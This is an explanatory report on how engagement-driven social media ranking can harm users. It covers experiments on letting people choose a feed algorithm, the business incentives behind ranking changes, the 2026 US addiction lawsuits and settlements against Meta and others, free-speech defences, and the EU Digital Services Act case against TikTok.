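A good quality score can keep clickbait out of a feed, but it can't reflect each viewer's circumstances. An excellent drama may keep someone up until 4 a.m., and a diet video that is fine for most people may harm someone with an eating disorder.

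### Letting people choose the algorithm

A platform could offer several rankings and let people choose, instead of finding one better objective. This protects them only if they can tell which ranking serves them. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) tested this in an online experiment with 284 Americans, who chose from ranked lists of lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10.

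Schleef first measured each person's attitude to risk to estimate which lotteries they should prefer. One algorithm ranked lotteries by their value to that person. The other favoured lotteries that the person would like and that cost the platform little. Participants used each algorithm for ten rounds. The algorithms were labelled "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2", and participants were not told how they worked.

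People partly adapted, taking the top lottery 45 per cent of the time with the first algorithm and 21 per cent with the second. But with the second they still chose lotteries that paid 70 cents less on average and were worth 57 cents less to them once Schleef adjusted for their attitude to risk.

Participants then received $1, which they could keep or spend on influencing which algorithm they would get for ten more rounds. Each algorithm had a 50 per cent chance by default, and each extra percentage point cost two cents. On average, participants spent 14 cents in favour of the better algorithm, which raised its chance to 57 per cent. The amount they spent was almost unrelated to what they stood to gain. Their gains, attitudes to risk, time saved and the order of the algorithms together explained about 3 per cent of the variation in spending.

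The price makes this result hard to interpret. Moving from an even chance to certainty cost $1, which was worth paying only if the better algorithm paid out over $2 more than the other. The difference wasn't that large for any participant, so someone who understood everything would have paid nothing, whether the gain was 20 cents or 90. The experiment shows that people paid for reasons other than money, but a free choice would have better tested whether they could identify the better algorithm. Schleef expects the choice to be harder on a real platform, where items differ in more ways. The lotteries also involved no temptation, whereas someone choosing a feed may know which one is better for them and still open the other.

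Few people may choose a ranking even when they can. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few per cent of people used ranking controls other than following accounts. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72 per cent did so, but when it hid them by default, 35 per cent left them hidden. The default ranking will therefore matter more than the number of rankings on offer.

Schleef suggests that platforms might charge for better recommendations. That would reward them for improving the paid ranking, but also for leaving the free one bad enough that people would pay to avoid it.

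### What a better ranking costs the platform

Cunningham and colleagues collected the first five results in this table from published research and leaked documents. The last two are the companies' own.

| Change | Effect on use |
|---|---|
| Facebook: mostly chronological feed | 20% less time over three months |
| Instagram: mostly chronological feed | 10% less time over three months |
| Twitter: long-term chronological feed | About 38% fewer tweets seen per day |
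| Facebook: some quality scores removed | 0.4% more posts seen after a month, but less activity after two years |
| YouTube: tabloid-style videos demoted | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks, but a gain after three months |
| Kuaishou: survey answers added | About 0.5% more watch time in a week |
| Facebook Reels: survey answers added | 5.2% more engagement |

Users spend less time on a platform with a chronological feed, which usually reduces its advertising income. The feed isn't clearly better for users either, since it raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by 70 per cent.

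The two quality results are more encouraging, but a company could easily miss the benefit. Platforms usually decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks. At that point, Facebook's quality scores would have looked like a small loss. A company could therefore make some improvements without sacrificing profit if it waited longer for the results.

The survey results probably make voluntary change look easier than it is. Companies have little reason to launch or publicise a ranking that pleased people more but shortened their visits. We therefore see the cases in which satisfaction and use rose together, and can't tell how many other rankings companies tested and dropped.

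Companies can also measure how much people use a product far more precisely than how much they benefit from it. Meta could detect a 0.03 per cent rise in visits, while an internal Facebook document described the company's measures of user sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". If a change clearly reduces visits and its benefit to users is uncertain, even staff who care about both are likely to reject it.

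Companies are therefore likely to remove content that users dislike and that brings in no extra use. They have much less reason to give up viewing that users don't want but can't resist. In the version of Kleinberg and colleagues' example where more tempting videos are also somewhat better, switching from the most engaging feed to the best one for users raises welfare from about zero to 6 but cuts sessions from more than 13 items to 6. A company that earned money in proportion to viewing would lose over half its income from each visit. Some users might also leave for a more tempting rival, and they would gain little from the change.

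A subscription service has more freedom to let viewing time fall, because someone who watches half as much still pays the same fee. It could accept shorter sessions as long as subscribers didn't cancel because they were using it less.

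## How courts and regulators treat it as consumer harm

Lawsuits might give companies a reason to give up viewing that people can't resist, which they may otherwise have little reason to do. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that thousands of individuals, school districts and public bodies in the United States have sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that they designed their apps to addict children. The companies deny this. Most of these claims rest on rules much older than social media. The table compares those rules with the European Union's Digital Services Act.

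| Legal route | What the company must have done | Connection to harm | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Designed a product carelessly or failed to warn of a danger | A substantial factor in one person's injury | It knew of the danger or should have known |
| Deceptive practice (New Mexico) | Misled consumers | None to an illness; the jury counted young people who lacked proper information | It knew the statement was misleading |
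| Public nuisance (New Mexico) | Interfered unreasonably with a right the whole public shares | One significant cause among others | Required by the statute, but not by the older common law |
| Digital Services Act | Failed to assess or reduce serious risks on a very large platform | No injured person needed | Not required |

American consumer law also forbids unfair practices. Under the federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. People who repeatedly try and fail to stop using an app may not be able to reasonably avoid the injury, even though anyone can close the app.

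### The Los Angeles verdict

K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, brought the first of the individual cases to reach a jury. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health problems, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent. The jury faulted the design of features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and the companies' failure to warn users about the risks, Scientific American reported.

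The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share is 70 per cent, or $4.2 million, and YouTube's is $1.8 million. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported. Both companies appealed in July. Meta argues that teenagers' mental health is complex and that nobody can link it to a single app.

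The small average effects in the deactivation trials don't refute this verdict, since a product can badly hurt one person while doing little to most. But a jury can't observe how someone would have grown up with a different feed, so it has to infer this from records and testimony. The features the jury faulted, such as infinite scroll and autoplay, are also separate from the ranking objective, since a chronological feed can have both.

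### New Mexico's two trials

The day before, a jury in Santa Fe had found against Meta on a different question, whether it had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, which prohibits misleading consumers. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 who had used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) records 75,000 violations at the maximum penalty of $5,000 each, or $375 million. The round count of 75,000 is evidently an estimate. For comparison, Instagram had an average of about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state between 2018 and 2024.

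This jury didn't have to decide whether Instagram had made anyone ill. Honest warnings might protect users who underestimate how hard an app is to stop using, but they would do less for people who already know they will spend too long on it.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the state's public nuisance claim without a jury and ruled for the state on 6 August. Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may stop the pollution but not close the factory. Biedscheid accepted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, most of it for treatment. Meta has said it will appeal.

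### What Meta knew

The state's best evidence came from Meta's internal documents. Witnesses described a 2018 report in which staff called autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications "addictive-like". According to a 2020 presentation, teenagers' appetite for novelty and reward, combined with an immature frontal cortex, made them very vulnerable. By 2022 Meta's researchers estimated that 18.3 per cent of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed behaviours associated with problematic use, and that 7.4 per cent used it at hours likely to displace sleep. A 2023 slide described ranking for teenagers as "especially driven by engagement terms".

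Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on social media algorithms, said that Meta could have given its recommenders other goals. It could have asked users more often what they valued, or measured value over long periods instead of relying on very short experiments, as he found it commonly did.

These documents are evidence against the idea that Meta unknowingly made an innocent design error, but they are weaker evidence of how much harm followed. An employee who calls a feature addictive has not measured its effect, and teenagers who were already sleeping badly may have picked up their phones because they were awake. Biedscheid also credited Meta with significant improvements to its protections for teenagers during the case.

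Some of the evidence concerned recommendations that harmed people other than the user who received them, a failure unrelated to self-control. The recommender may have correctly predicted what that user wanted. In 2019 Meta tested what Instagram recommended to adults it had identified as groomers, and found that 26 per cent of the recommended accounts belonged to teenagers. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the product was "very good at connecting people with interests", including when the interest was young girls.

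### Whether the platforms caused the harm

Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, gave the court its most precise estimates. He reviewed the medical literature and analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico pupils, adjusting for other influences the survey recorded. He concluded that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Among children with any mental health concern, the proportion was 21 per cent.

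Together, those figures imply that nearly half of all children had a concern, so the category must be broad. If distress follows a bell curve, they also imply that social media raised the average child's distress by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That is roughly four times the improvement adults reported after five extra weeks off Facebook. Children may well be more vulnerable than adults, and five weeks away may not reverse the effects of years of use. But researchers can adjust only for what a survey measures, and some teenagers may turn to social media because they are unhappy.

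Three experts for Meta testified that scientific studies don't definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh studies alongside clinicians' experience, school staff's testimony and the company's documents. The disagreement is partly about the standard for causation. The jury instruction he used as a guide requires a significant link to the harm and allows for other causes, so a scientist could reasonably call the question open while a court finds that the state has proved its case.

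The New Mexico trials tested the first two of the four steps from proxy to harm most directly, and the judge found that Meta had designed its platforms and recommenders to maximise engagement. On exploitation, he found that the platforms took advantage of teenagers' developing brains. The evidence for the last step mostly concerned social media as a whole, or Instagram with all its features. No one showed the court what happened to teenagers who had the same app with a different ranking. In *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026), Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics says that the evidence for each feature alone will be weaker because the combination makes the difference. She may be right, but that leaves a court with little guidance on which feature to change.

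### The settlement with the states

On 18 August another trial began in Oakland, over claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. In its second week, the states showed an Instagram design director a slide from 2023 that read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." He said he didn't remember writing it, according to Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). The next morning Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, without admitting liability. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) values the settlement at $17 billion, the usual figure, though other accounts range from $16.7 billion to $18 billion.

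EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, lists the main terms. The table sets them beside the New Mexico order. Both apply to users under 18.

| | New Mexico order | Settlement with the states |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram together | Two hours a day by default; only a parent can raise it |
| Night | No push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., with exceptions | No access by default |
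| School hours | No push notifications, with exceptions | Notifications muted by default |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees | Hidden by default |
| Autoplay | Unchanged | Teenagers can turn it off, and parents can make that the default |
| Infinite scroll | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Ranking | Unchanged | Teenagers can choose a chronological feed, and parents can make it the default |

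Only the last row concerns ranking, and it doesn't require Meta to change what its ranked feed optimises. Few teenagers are likely to choose a chronological feed on their own, just as few people hid like counts when Meta left the choice to them. The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, objects in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that capturing young people's attention is "the business model working as intended".

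The time limit could still matter a great deal. The heaviest 1 per cent of teenage Facebook users in New Mexico spent at least 290 minutes a day on it, so a two-hour limit would cut their use by more than half. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the earlier user who wants five items views nine and has a welfare of 1. If the app closes after six items, this user views 5.1 on average, of which 1.4 are unwanted, and welfare rises to 2.3. No other fixed limit does better for this user, because a tighter one cuts off too much wanted viewing and a looser one allows too much unwanted viewing. Removing the pull would raise welfare to 5.

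Teenagers can also switch to other apps. Meta (2026) has called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits, saying the protections will be truly effective only if they do. Limits on its competitors would suit Meta commercially, but people who left Instagram in the deactivation trial did move to other apps.

### Cases that end before a verdict

The second Los Angeles trial ended in settlements, so there was no verdict to show whether another jury would agree with the first. It concerned two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., who said they had begun using YouTube as early as age three and the other platforms at about nine. Both had already settled with TikTok and YouTube when Meta settled with S.J., days before jury selection began on 28 October. Meta settled with K.D.B. two days after jury selection began, and Snap settled with both teenagers on 2 November, as CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement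 in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026) reported.

Other test cases have gone the same way. The two teenagers next in line after K.G.M. settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies. A settlement may reflect the cost of a trial and the risk of a large award as much as the strength of the evidence. It also leaves everyone else without a finding on what caused the harm. (A $25 billion penalty against Meta in New Mexico in October came from a separate case about privacy and hate speech.)

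### Speech or product design?

Biedscheid agreed that autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations help make teenagers' use compulsive, but he ordered no change to any of them. He reasoned that restricting Meta alone could damage it unreasonably while its competitors carried on, and he found the state's proposals for the algorithm "vague and aspirational". He also thought that ordering Meta to change how it presents posts would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what their users publish.

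Meta has made the free-speech argument itself. Its federal *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) describes its feeds as the selection and ranking of posts, quoting *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case in which the majority treated the curation of some feeds as protected expression. On this view, a court that penalises an absorbing feed is treating editorial choices as a product defect. The concern is plausible, since the makers of short melodramas also end their episodes in ways that make it hard to stop, and few people would want a jury to decide how those episodes end.

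Plaintiffs reply that they object to how the platforms work, not to any particular post. Biedscheid accepted this when he found Meta liable, holding that the claim concerned the platforms' design rather than other people's content. He relied partly on *Anderson v. TikTok*, in which a federal appeals court ruled that TikTok's recommendations were its own expressive activity, so Section 230 didn't protect them. That reasoning removes the Section 230 defence but strengthens a First Amendment defence, because the First Amendment protects a company's own expression.

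In *Moody*, the Supreme Court left open how to treat feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave. A feed that ranked purely by predicted engagement would come close to that description, and calling it an editorial judgement would be odd if no editor had a view about what it should contain. A company might therefore have a better claim to protection if it ranked posts by its own view of their quality than if it ranked them by what kept people scrolling. Real feeds are mixed, though, since companies also demote posts that break their rules.

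### The European approach

The Digital Services Act avoids some of these difficulties because it regulates how a company handles risk. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union must assess the risks their services create, including serious harm to physical and mental well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce them, which can include changing the recommender. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

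One of the Commission's early cases concerned TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for tasks such as watching and liking videos and let them exchange the points for rewards. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024, and in August it made TikTok's promise to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU legally binding.

In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breached the Act. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender, and said TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, including children. Its suggested remedies included effective screen-time breaks and, unlike the American order and settlement, changes to the recommender. TikTok rejected the finding, which it can contest before the Commission reaches a decision.

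The Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act, which would update consumer law to deal with problems including addictive design and manipulative interfaces. The Commission held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year.
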